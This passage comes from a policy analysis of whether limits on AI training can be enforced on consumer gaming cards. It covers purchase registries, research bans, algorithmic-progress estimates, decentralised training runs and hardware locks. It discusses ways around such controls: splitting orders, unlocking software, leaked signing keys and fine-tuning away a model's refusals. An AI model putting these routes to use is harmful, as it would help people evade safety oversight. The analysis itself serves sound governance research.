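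Registering cross-border sales requires other governments to cooperate. Convergence Analysis found US precedents for making American companies report transfers of military technology, but none for enforcing such reporting on transfers between two foreign organisations. The United States could threaten to cut off companies that refused, though Convergence Analysis expects allies to object strongly. Smugglers evade even strict controls. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) reports an estimate that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. No similar estimate exists for gaming cards, but they are easier to buy, and a traveller can carry one in hand luggage. Under a treaty, people from other countries could buy their cards in a country that kept poor records.

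### A hundred thousand false alarms

A registry that only counted cards under each name would raise few false alarms, because hardly anyone owns 38 of them, but it would miss a careful offender, who would not register that many under one name. To catch such offenders, officials would have to look for indirect signs, such as several buyers at one address, cards resold within days, or owners who report an unusual number of broken cards. Families, student houses, repair shops and second-hand dealers would produce the same signs.

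Suppose a country has ten million registered owners, ten of whom are secretly gathering cards for forbidden training. Officials have a test that flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The test would flag about 100,000 innocent people along with the nine offenders, so fewer than one in 11,000 of the people flagged would be guilty.

If each investigation took five hours, officials would spend 500,000 hours investigating innocent people, which is a year's work for about 300 investigators. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 1.1 million before half of the people flagged were guilty.

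If officials added a second test that was just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 1,000 innocent people and eight offenders would still be flagged. The mistakes probably would not be independent, because the obvious second test is high electricity use, and both tests would likely flag an animator with several cards. The number of home visits would therefore depend on how well officials could recognise legitimate users of many cards.

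### Registering only bulk buyers

A registry that exempted small purchases would avoid most of these false alarms. CNAS suggests that random inspections could exempt purchases of eight or fewer AI chips, as long as such purchases remained a small part of the market. Purchases that small make up nearly the whole market for gaming cards, so the same exemption would limit the registry to businesses and a few enthusiasts.

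Suppose 20,000 people and companies buy more than eight cards in a year, and all ten offenders are among them. The table compares registering only these buyers with registering everyone, using the same test.

| Who is in the registry | People checked | Offenders flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | 10,000,000 | 9 | 100,000 |
| All owners, with a second independent test | 10,000,000 | 8 | 1,000 |
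| Buyers of more than eight cards | 20,000 | 9 | 200 |

Two hundred investigations a year is manageable, and many of the buyers would be companies that already keep purchase records. CNAS also proposes a licence for large exports of AI chips. Officials would normally approve it, on conditions such as a visit to the customer's premises and a promise to get permission before reselling. The seller might need to apply only once for each customer. Under a similar domestic rule, an animation studio would need one visit and could then buy as many cards as it needed.

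The calculation assumes that offenders buy in bulk, but they would have good reason to split their orders. Someone could get 38 cards from five shops by ordering eight or fewer from each. US export rules already forbid splitting orders to stay under a value limit, but CNAS points out that smugglers could ignore this. To detect split orders, shops would have to identify even people who bought only one card and compare records with each other, which would bring back the registry of everyone. A government could limit the intrusion by leaving records of small sales with the shops and requiring a court order to search them. Investigators could then follow up a specific suspicion but not search the whole population for unusual buyers.

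A bulk-buyer registry is therefore the better choice while a dangerous cluster needs dozens of cards. It would deter careless offenders and make careful ones buy from more sellers, while placing little burden on anyone else. That advantage would not last if training methods kept improving. If the limit fell threefold each year, five RTX 5090s would exceed it after two years, so an exemption for eight cards would be too generous. Barnett expects controls on computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A registry could list every owner of such a card, but it would not show which owners were using it for training.

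## Restricting research so that home computers stay below the danger level

Every way of controlling home computers gets harder as training methods improve, so governments could instead try to stop the methods from improving. If gaming cards could never train a dangerous model, governments could leave their owners alone.

MIRI's draft agreement takes this approach. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They include it because AI models improve through better algorithms as well as more computation, so progress would continue if governments limited only computation.

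### MIRI's case for a research ban

Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady threefold fall each year in the computation needed for training. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the required computation by an estimated 7.2 times, about two years of ordinary progress. After another jump of that size, 16 H100s could train in 101 days a model that had previously taken them two years. To compensate, the coalition would have to cut its limit to 2.2 H100-equivalents, which six RTX 5090s exceed. Steady progress would give officials time to see that the limit was failing, but a jump might come with little warning.

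An approach other than today's deep learning might need far less computation still. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests much more efficient methods are possible.

### What the draft would restrict

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on chip design and on methods for training a model across scattered, unmonitored sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

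An international office would class restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

The line between general and applied research would be hard to draw. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives FlashAttention and mixture-of-experts as examples of algorithmic progress. FlashAttention arranges certain calculations to suit the design of the chip, and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each fragment of text. Methods like these could help a medical model as well as a chatbot, so officials would have to decide whether a medical team that discovered a similar method could publish it.

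The draft also requires a list of approved techniques. Inspectors approving a training run above 10^22 FLOP would see the code and data, and the run could use only methods on the list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

Most home training would never trigger that check, because under the draft's assumptions a single RTX 5090 would take about nine months to perform 10^22 FLOP. Someone testing new methods at home would be breaking the research ban, but no inspector would see the code.

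### Keeping track of researchers

For research on that scale, officials would have to watch people instead of training runs. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

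An agency in each government would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they now work, and place auditors in former AI companies. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if they needed it, asylum.

Governments could also pay researchers to do something else. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would be less likely to help other countries build nuclear weapons. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year.

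These measures would work best against companies and universities. Scher and colleagues concede that a project to develop a different kind of AI might involve only a few people with ordinary hardware. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also accepts that a ban would not stop everyone, but argues that it would slow those who continued by cutting off their funding and most of their collaborators.

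### How fast methods improve

The value of a ban depends on how fast methods would improve without one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates. The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who used data from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other colleagues, puts the rate at sixfold. Aaron Scher, who helped write MIRI's draft, then published a best guess of twentyfold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The Epoch AI article's own guess is tenfold.

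The last column of the table shows how soon a single RTX 5090 would exceed the draft's cluster limit if the coalition lowered the limit at each rate.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Range | Time until one card exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 3.3 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6× | 2–50× | 2 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 19 months |
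| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2–200× | 15 months |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The later estimates also include some of the gains from post-training, which developers use to teach models to reason. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests.

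Scher also asked a different question, which was how long it takes after one model reaches a given score for someone to match it with less computation. Developers who are catching up know that the score is possible, and they can train on the first model's output, a technique called distillation. The main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to exclude distilled models.

For each score, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average, but individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese Qwen family released seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with about a tenth of the training computation, which would be a roughly 40-fold drop over a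 year.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the result depended on two models whose training was wasteful. Scher removed both, and the average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16. Shah then withdrew that objection and agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. He still thought Scher's figure was too high, because developers tune newer models more closely to the tests and let them use more computation when answering.

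*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three lower estimates of about three- to fourfold a year, though one is an informal guess by Anthropic's chief executive and another is based on the price of running models. Nobody has good enough data to settle which estimate is right, since companies rarely publish how much computation they used.

If a dangerous model already exists, the catch-up rate is the more relevant one for home computers, because people at home would be trying to reproduce that model. But distillation only reduces the compute needed for existing abilities and doesn't add new ones. If the coalition stopped large-scale training before anyone built a dangerous model, people at home would have none to copy, and Scher's figure would probably overstate the risk.

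A cap on training might also slow algorithmic progress by itself. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the innovations it tested gave small gains, less than tenfold in total. Most of the past decade's progress in pre-training came from a few methods that help more as training runs get larger. In an example from Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if training runs had not grown.

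That would help the regime, since home training runs are small. But the FutureTech researchers ran no experiment above 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated their results to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also thinks much of the progress came from better training data, which may help small models too. It notes that models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training computation.

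### Could people find a cheaper method at home?

In the LessWrong exchange about signed code, the participant who proposed that rule also argued that ending industrial-scale research would be enough. He was about 85% confident of this, and did not expect independent researchers to find a way to train superintelligence cheaply any time soon. He thought governments could let related computer science work continue, but that officials should visit anyone about to publish a method that doubled training efficiency.

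A participant's forecast in another online discussion suggests that progress does depend heavily on growth in computing power, but that the effect of stopping this growth depends on when it stops. The participant's model predicted that AI would fully automate coding in 2030. If growth stopped at the start of 2027, the date moved to 2039. If it stopped at the start of 2029, the date moved only to March 2031.

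Others in the first exchange replied that researchers could test new ideas on very little hardware, so governments would have to suppress research or publication as well. FutureTech's study supports the claim about hardware. Its largest experiments used 10^18 FLOP, which one RTX 5090 could perform in about 40 minutes under the draft's assumptions.

The proposer accepted that governments would have to suppress some research and publishing, but he and his critic disagreed about how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who found that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. This is an obstacle for someone trying to improve the largest models, but it would be less of one for someone looking for a method that works on a home computer, because they could test it at full size on the same machine.

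The history of the transformer offers evidence for both sides. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, but they trained their largest version in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips. The design's full value became clear only when companies used it in much larger training runs.

Nick Tarleton thought a much more efficient approach could come from theory alone, which would leave no experiments to detect. He also expected many people to continue AI research on their own if institutions had to stop, whereas few people try to improve nuclear weapons in their spare time. Stopping these independent AI researchers would require more restrictions on speech.

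The proposer agreed that more people would be interested in AI, but he expected a ban to come with a strong social stigma that would keep most of them away. There is some precedent for such restraint among scientists, since biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed not to carry out certain dangerous genetic experiments. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a similar agreement in AI would be welcome, but that legal limits are necessary because much of the field still celebrates more capable models. The proposer conceded that a stigma could break down, and that the remaining time would then be shorter because other sciences would have advanced.

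Another participant guessed that ending large investments would barely slow the core research while greatly delaying its visible results. Governments would then see fewer alarming demonstrations before a breakthrough. Experts in the relevant theory might still notice that a breakthrough was close, but they would have less evidence to show others.

### The comparison with nuclear secrecy

The proposer based much of his case on nuclear weapons, saying that the IAEA had "heavily curtailed" research into making them more cheaply. This overstates the agency's role, because national secrecy laws do more to restrict such research. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out independently. A similar law for AI could cover a training method that someone discovered at home.

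The courts have not settled whether the American rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would raise the same free-speech question in a field with far more researchers outside government. The United States treated encryption as a military export until 1996, but the encryption program PGP still spread abroad.

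Another participant in the exchange pointed out that even nuclear research is less restricted than the comparison suggests. Scientists have studied how to enrich uranium with lasers since the 1970s, and some version of this might one day be cheap enough to use in a basement. As far as the participant knew, officials would question someone building a system to enrich uranium by the kilogram, but researchers could freely invent the lasers that might make it possible and publish their work. The participant's doctoral adviser wrote a book in the 1980s that had a chapter on laser separation but no warning about weapons.

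The participant had low confidence in this account, and officials do sometimes step in earlier. In 2001 the United States classified information about SILEX, a laser method that an Australian company had developed privately. Still, the participant's example shows how a government can leave basic science open and restrict only the last steps. That has worked so far partly because no one has found a very cheap laser method.

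Nuclear secrecy also has a backup that a research ban would lack. If someone published a cheap way to enrich uranium, governments could still control the uranium. The AI equivalent would be controlling the chips, but millions of people already have those at home, and the ban is meant to make controlling them unnecessary. A leaked training method would therefore do more damage than a leaked enrichment method, and anyone could copy it for free.

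### What a ban cannot undo

Even a perfectly enforced ban would leave people with the methods already published and the models already released. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them free to download. The draft's ceiling on post-training would not stop developers from using these models' output to train smaller ones.

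AI companies also have unpublished methods. If an employee leaked one after the ban began, it would lower the computation needed, just as a new discovery would. Officials could not take the method back, even if they punished the employee.

Keeping track of researchers works only while people do the research. Scher and colleagues warn that if AI systems that could automate much of it already existed, governments would have to control running models as well as training them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that people could easily copy such systems and might not need much hardware to run them. If one were already public, officials who monitored every AI researcher could still miss the research it was doing on a home computer.

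## How much dangerous training consumer devices could support

Exempting home computers is a cheap option if people can't do much forbidden AI work on them. That work could take three forms, which need very different amounts of computation:

- People could train a large model from scratch, which MIRI's draft forbids above 10^24 FLOP.
- They could take a model that a company has already released and train it further, which the draft forbids above 10^23 FLOP.
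- They could run a released model as it is, which a cap on training doesn't cover.

Nobody could train a large model from scratch on one gaming card. An RTX 5090 would need 76 years to reach 10^24 FLOP under the draft's assumptions, or about 300 years if it ran in the more accurate 16-bit mode at half its rated speed. How much training consumer devices could support therefore depends mainly on how many cards people could get to work together.

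### Pooling cards over the internet

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates a run across several sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their own hardware without a central coordinator. Home computers are mainly useful for decentralised training.

Slow internet connections are the main obstacle to training large models on consumer devices. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits a second. If home computers exchanged every update in full at that speed, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years. Developers avoid most of this delay by having each participant train a separate copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the changes, and by compressing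 those changes.

Training copies of a model separately and periodically averaging them wastes some of the work, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging loses part of what each has learned. The loss grows with the number of participants. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation. If the loss kept growing at that rate, 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model, but this estimate extrapolates a long way from eight participants.

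The best evidence about home hardware comes from a public experiment in May and June 2026, in which the company Pluralis Research trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on machines connected over the internet (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Pluralis split the model into seven parts so that no graphics card had to hold all of it. Contributors needed a card with at least 24 GB of memory and a download speed of 200 megabits a second. Of the contributors' machines, 55% had RTX 4090s or 5090s, and most of the others had workstation cards.

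In 40 days the network performed 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, three times the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval. It ran at about 24% of the cards' rated speed and, by Avraham and colleagues' figures, was 63% as efficient as a data-centre run on H100s. Its results were slightly worse than those of a comparison run on a dedicated cluster. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison shows the effect of the unreliable network but not of the compression.

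About 100 machines were training the model at any one time, with a combined rating of roughly 40 H100-equivalents. At the same pace, they would have needed three and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Volunteers supplied only part of this computing power. Pluralis itself ran the first and last parts of the model, on machines that had 30% of the total.

The largest decentralised training run so far by computation is Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half the draft's Strict Threshold. It took less than six months. Its developer, Templar, says the run began on 12 September 2025, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) dates the announcement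 of the finished model to 10 March 2026.

Covenant-72B provides little evidence about gaming cards, however, because each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100-equivalents, so every participant's server would have been a covered cluster by itself. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, counts about 20 participants. *Orion-100B*, a post by the rival developer Macrocosmos, puts the cost at about $50 an hour per participant and concludes that "almost no one can join".

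Macrocosmos has since trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls this the largest decentralised run ever announced. The model has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its training run was probably smaller, because 48 A100s would need a year at full rated speed to match the computation used for Covenant-72B. In April 2026 BlockEden.xyz reported plans for a trillion-parameter model on the network that produced Covenant-72B.

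*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that a developer could exceed the draft's cap with about $1.6 million of hardware kept below the reporting limit. The estimate comes from a simulation for MIRI that modelled data-centre chips.

### Ten thousand cards for a year

Kryś and colleagues wanted someone to estimate how much computing power people could pool from consumer cards. A rough upper bound needs only a few assumptions.

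Suppose 10,000 people each run an RTX 5090 for a year without stopping. In the slower 16-bit mode, the card is rated at 209.5 trillion operations a second. If the network achieves 24% of that, as Pluralis did, the total is:

10,000 × 209.5 × 10^12 × 0.24 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 16 times the draft's Strict Threshold. After the sixfold coordination loss, it is equivalent to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a data centre, a little less than DeepSeek-V3 took. The loss makes the model worse but does not affect whether the run is legal, because the cap counts every operation the chips perform, including wasted ones.

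The next table varies the assumptions. The first row uses the draft's assumptions (8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed), and the other rows use those from the calculation above. For 600 cards, the coordination loss would be about 3.5-fold.

| Cards and use | FLOP performed in a year | Equivalent in one data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 cards, the draft's assumptions | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
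| 10,000 cards, running all day | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 cards, six hours a day | 4.0 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^23 |
| 600 cards, running all day | 9.5 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^23 |

The last row is closest to what volunteers have offered. During its run, Pluralis received requests to join from 612 different internet addresses. It admitted at most 60 contributors at a time, so more people might have volunteered if there had been room. But Pluralis's project was legal and had a public website, while an illegal one would have to recruit without attracting police attention.

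People have pooled more hardware than this for other purposes. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research, had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network as fast as Folding@home was then could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. By the same extrapolation, spreading training across so many participants would reduce this about 11.5-fold, to the equivalent of just under 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Kryś and colleagues warn against translating Folding@home's speed directly into AI training, because the work is so different.

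Decentralised runs have also grown by about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading companies' runs, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade because it doesn't expect their developers to gather enough hardware. This forecast is less reassuring for a regime like MIRI's, where the networks only have to pass a fixed cap and Covenant-72B was already halfway there. However, much of the recent growth came from data-centre chips, which the regime would monitor.

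A regulator could also shut down the networks that exist today. Pluralis used a central service to decide who could join, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their results through a commercial storage company. Kryś and colleagues are more worried about a future network whose participants coordinate everything among themselves, because a regulator would have nobody it could order to stop. No training project had achieved this when they wrote in 2025, though some developers were aiming for it.

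### A national stockpile

A government could collect far more gaming cards than volunteers could. Before 2025, IAPS simulated how many high-end cards Chinese buyers could acquire by 2035 if they wanted as many as possible. It considered three scenarios:

- In the baseline scenario, buyers import cards legally but hold back enough to avoid provoking tighter American controls. IAPS thought this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly worked and the policy on consumer cards didn't change much.
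- In the massive investment scenario, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considered this implausible, because imports on that scale would provoke a response, and used it as an upper bound.
- In the improved enforcement scenario, they can buy fewer cards legally and have to smuggle some.

The simulations suggested that a well-funded buyer could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards in ten years, and that better policy and enforcement would cut this to about a third. IAPS expected data-centre chips to train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. Even so, it thought the buyer could use the stockpile to quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It also thought that within five years the stockpile could supply as much computation as it expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5, which didn't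 yet exist.

Rahman cites a plausible estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At the efficiency of the Pluralis run, 100,000 RTX 5090s would perform that many operations in about seven weeks. According to the same source, GPT-5 took about three times as much compute, so the same cards would need about five months.

IAPS didn't expect the stockpile to keep China level with the leading companies. It would probably provide at most a fifth of the computing power China would get from its own AI chips. Whether anyone built one would depend mainly on how good those chips became, and also on how easily buyers could smuggle data-centre chips or rent them abroad.

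China has less reason to stockpile gaming cards than it did then. The United States has tightened its controls on them, as IAPS thought it might, but China has reportedly barred one of the cards itself, and Washington is now willing to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the maximum allowed sales would raise China's total processing power more than 250% above its projected 2026 level. It also discusses a purchase of 280,000 H200s by one company, DeepSeek. Those chips would match the computing rate of about 660,000 RTX 5090s, so one legal order could replace years of collecting gaming cards.

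If a treaty put every data-centre chip under monitoring, gaming cards would become more attractive to a country that wanted to cheat. But a warehouse with 100,000 of them would draw about 58 megawatts at full load, and it would be a covered cluster even if the treaty exempted cards in people's homes.

### Further training of released models

Improving a finished model takes much less computation than making one. After the main run, Covenant-72B's developers trained it on another 14.8 billion tokens of examples to make it a better chatbot. This training took about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, just over 1% of the original training. It would fall below both the draft's 10^23 FLOP ceiling on post-training and its reporting threshold. At the efficiency of the Pluralis run, about 50 RTX 5090s could do this training in a month.

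Further training can improve a model substantially. The Chinese model Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Four and a half months later, university researchers released s1-32B, a version they had trained further to reason at length, which scored about 60%. Someone with harmful intentions could use further training to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

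Further training of an existing model also suits loose networks. In reinforcement learning, participants can generate attempts at a task separately and need to communicate much less often than in training from scratch. The largest decentralised example that Epoch AI found was INTELLECT-2, in which the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve a released model with 32 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they couldn't tell whether the decentralised network caused this. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

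Memory limits someone working alone more than speed does, because a 32 GB card can fully train a model of at most two billion parameters. Developers often get around this by training only a small part of a larger model, which is enough to change its style or behavior but is less suited to teaching it something entirely new.

### Running released models

People can already run fairly advanced models at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on a single RTX 5090 matched the best models from six to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 53 on a combined index of AI tests in July 2025, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, released the previous December.

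The real lag may be longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. Two of its four measures are mainly multiple-choice exams, and a third records which chatbot's answers people prefer, so these three show little about how well a model would carry out a long project by itself. The data also end in August 2025. More recently, the investor Tunguz claimed that a Google model that runs on a phone had matched GPT-4o within 23 months of GPT-4o's release, but he based the comparison on one coding test.

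Models too large for one card can run across several people's cards. In BigScience's *Petals*, volunteers each load part of a model with up to 405 billion parameters. It produces up to six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, so a 1,000-token answer takes nearly three minutes at best. This speed is tolerable for a conversation but too slow for an attacker who wants thousands of copies working at once. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a released model on a large scale still takes specialised hardware that most people can't afford.

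The lag would probably grow under a tool-only regime, because the small models that caught up so quickly came mostly from companies with data centres, some of which trained them on the output of larger models. If governments stopped those companies from making more capable models, new models would reach home computers much more slowly. People would still have everything released before the rules began, so the regime's start date may matter more for this kind of leakage than any rule about gaming cards.

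### Individuals, volunteers, companies and states

The table sorts these estimates by who might do the training. The estimates cover what the hardware could do, not whether anyone would try.

| Actor | Training from scratch | Further training | Running released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual with one or two cards | Small models; 10^24 FLOP would take decades or centuries | Small models, or small changes to larger ones | Models 6–12 months behind the best, as of 2025 |
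| Volunteer group | 3 × 10^22 FLOP achieved, with the organiser's help; 10^24 possible with about 600 cards in just over a year | Models with tens of billions of parameters | The largest released models, slowly |
| Company | 10^24 FLOP within a year, with about $1.3 million of gaming cards | Most released models | Many copies at once |
| State | GPT-4's computation in weeks, with 100,000 cards | Any released model | Many copies at once |

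An exemption for personal devices mostly helps individuals and volunteers. Individuals can't train a large model from scratch. Volunteers might, but they would need either hundreds of people to keep a secret for a year or a network the authorities couldn't shut down. The exemption wouldn't protect a company that put 630 cards in a building, because the draft allows only 37, but inspectors would still have to find the building. Companies would also have practical problems using gaming cards. IAPS lists unsuitable drivers, bulky card designs and a lack of technical support, but thinks a substantial engineering effort could overcome them.

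### Size and danger

None of this shows whether a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be dangerous. GPT-4 used about 20 times that much compute and did not cause a catastrophe. Covenant-72B used half of 10^24 FLOP and performed roughly as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Clark thinks people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it is a bit old-fashioned now.

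The same amount of computation may produce a much more capable model later. In Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA-Diamond in June 2023, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Two years later Hunyuan-4B, from the Chinese company Tencent, scored 61%, though Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many. A ban on research is meant to prevent such gains. If methods instead kept improving threefold each year, 10,000 cards that could match a 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP run today would in three years match one that now takes 7 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-5 took.

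A small model can also be dangerous in a single subject. Rahman notes that the US executive order on AI in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The officials who wrote it evidently thought a biological model might deserve attention at a thousandth of the compute. A network like the one Pluralis assembled would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 130 days.

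The danger also depends partly on how well other people have prepared. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if defences against decentralised models are good enough and those models stay well behind the best ones. The same argument supports adapting to leakage.

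## Whether controls hold on hardware that people own

Controls built into gaming cards could prevent much of this forbidden training, but only while they keep working. The card's owner is in the best position to break them, because the owner can take the card apart in private, with no time limit.

### Why possession matters

In a data centre, other people can check the hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification describes measures that inspectors could take almost immediately with current technology: counting the chips, examining them for tampering and setting up cameras. An operator who ruined chips while trying to unlock them would have to explain the damage, whereas someone at home could ruin three cards while learning to unlock a fourth without anyone knowing.

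The security features on today's AI chips mostly protect against attackers who can't physically tamper with the hardware. Nvidia's H100 offers confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data secret from other users of the same machine and from the company that runs it. Its designers assumed that the data centre would keep strangers away from the hardware. According to a RAND report cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The owner of a gaming card controls physical access to it and is also the person the control is meant to restrict.

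Scher and colleagues think that current technology for monitoring chips remotely probably has weaknesses that owners could exploit to evade it. They would therefore keep inspectors in data centres, or switch the chips there off, until the technology matures. Neither option suits a home, because built-in controls are supposed to make inspections unnecessary, and switching the chips off would amount to a ban.

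Most gamers have neither the skill nor the equipment to attack a chip, but this protects the control only if they can't benefit from an attack by someone who has both.

### Defeats that spread and defeats that do not

Suppose a country has ten million gaming cards with built-in controls. A skilled team might need a year to write a program that removes the controls, but once it was released, anyone could download it and unlock a card in minutes. The controls would then restrict only people who chose to leave them on.

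Now suppose that unlocking a card takes a technician two hours at a workbench. Unlocking all ten million would take 20 million hours, or a year's work for about 10,000 technicians, so nearly all the cards would stay locked even if everyone knew how to unlock them. A volunteer network of 10,000 cards would also be hard to assemble. Its members could all run an unlocking program on the same evening, but for manual unlocking they would have to send their cards to a workshop, which would need ten technicians for a year.

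If each card must be unlocked by hand, a mass-market control stays largely intact, but one offender may still be able to unlock enough cards to exceed MIRI's cluster limit. That currently takes 38 cards, which a technician working at two hours per card could unlock in 76 hours, or about two weeks' work. If the limit fell by two-thirds each year, five cards would exceed it after two years, and a technician could unlock them in ten hours.

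Manufacturers can sometimes repair a weakness after selling the cards. The security module that CNAS proposes would force owners to install the corrected software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds protection against "roll-back", in which an owner returns to an older version with a known weakness. Both measures fail if an attacker has disabled the part of the chip that enforces updates. An update also cannot repair a flaw in the permanent circuits, so the manufacturer would have to wait for owners to replace their cards.

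*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes thousands of security blocks, meant to reverse the usual problem that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. The blocks would make attacks by hand much slower, but they would help less against a design mistake, because every block on every card would contain it.

Controls could also fail across an entire generation of cards because of a breach before sale. A leaked signing key would let outsiders issue licences that all the cards would accept, and a spy at a factory could add a hidden weakness to a whole production run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this kind of sabotage a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips.

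### The record so far

Consumer locks and commercial chip security have a mixed record:

- Nvidia began selling cards with its mining limiter in February 2021, and by May 2022 miners could download software that restored full speed on most of them.
- People have unlocked most of the major games consoles and many versions of the iPhone, though some models held out for years.
- IAPS cites news reports from before 2025 of Chinese workshops altering gaming cards to make them more suitable for AI.
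- In October 2025, university researchers reported that someone with physical access could defeat the confidential-computing protections of current Intel and AMD server processors, which also undermined Nvidia's.

Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining is the closest precedent, because it restricted one kind of calculation and was built into ordinary gaming cards. It lasted about 15 months, and weakened before that, while a card may last six years. Nvidia did not need the limiter for much longer, because Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, but a cap on AI training has no similar end date.

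Console makers can ban altered machines from their online services, which many players want to use. A regulator would lack that advantage, because someone training a forbidden model doesn't need an online service from the card's manufacturer.

The Chinese workshops' work suggests that altering cards by hand can become a business when the result is valuable enough, so the two hours in the example above might be less of an obstacle than they seem. However, the workshops did not have to defeat a control on AI training, because the cards had none.

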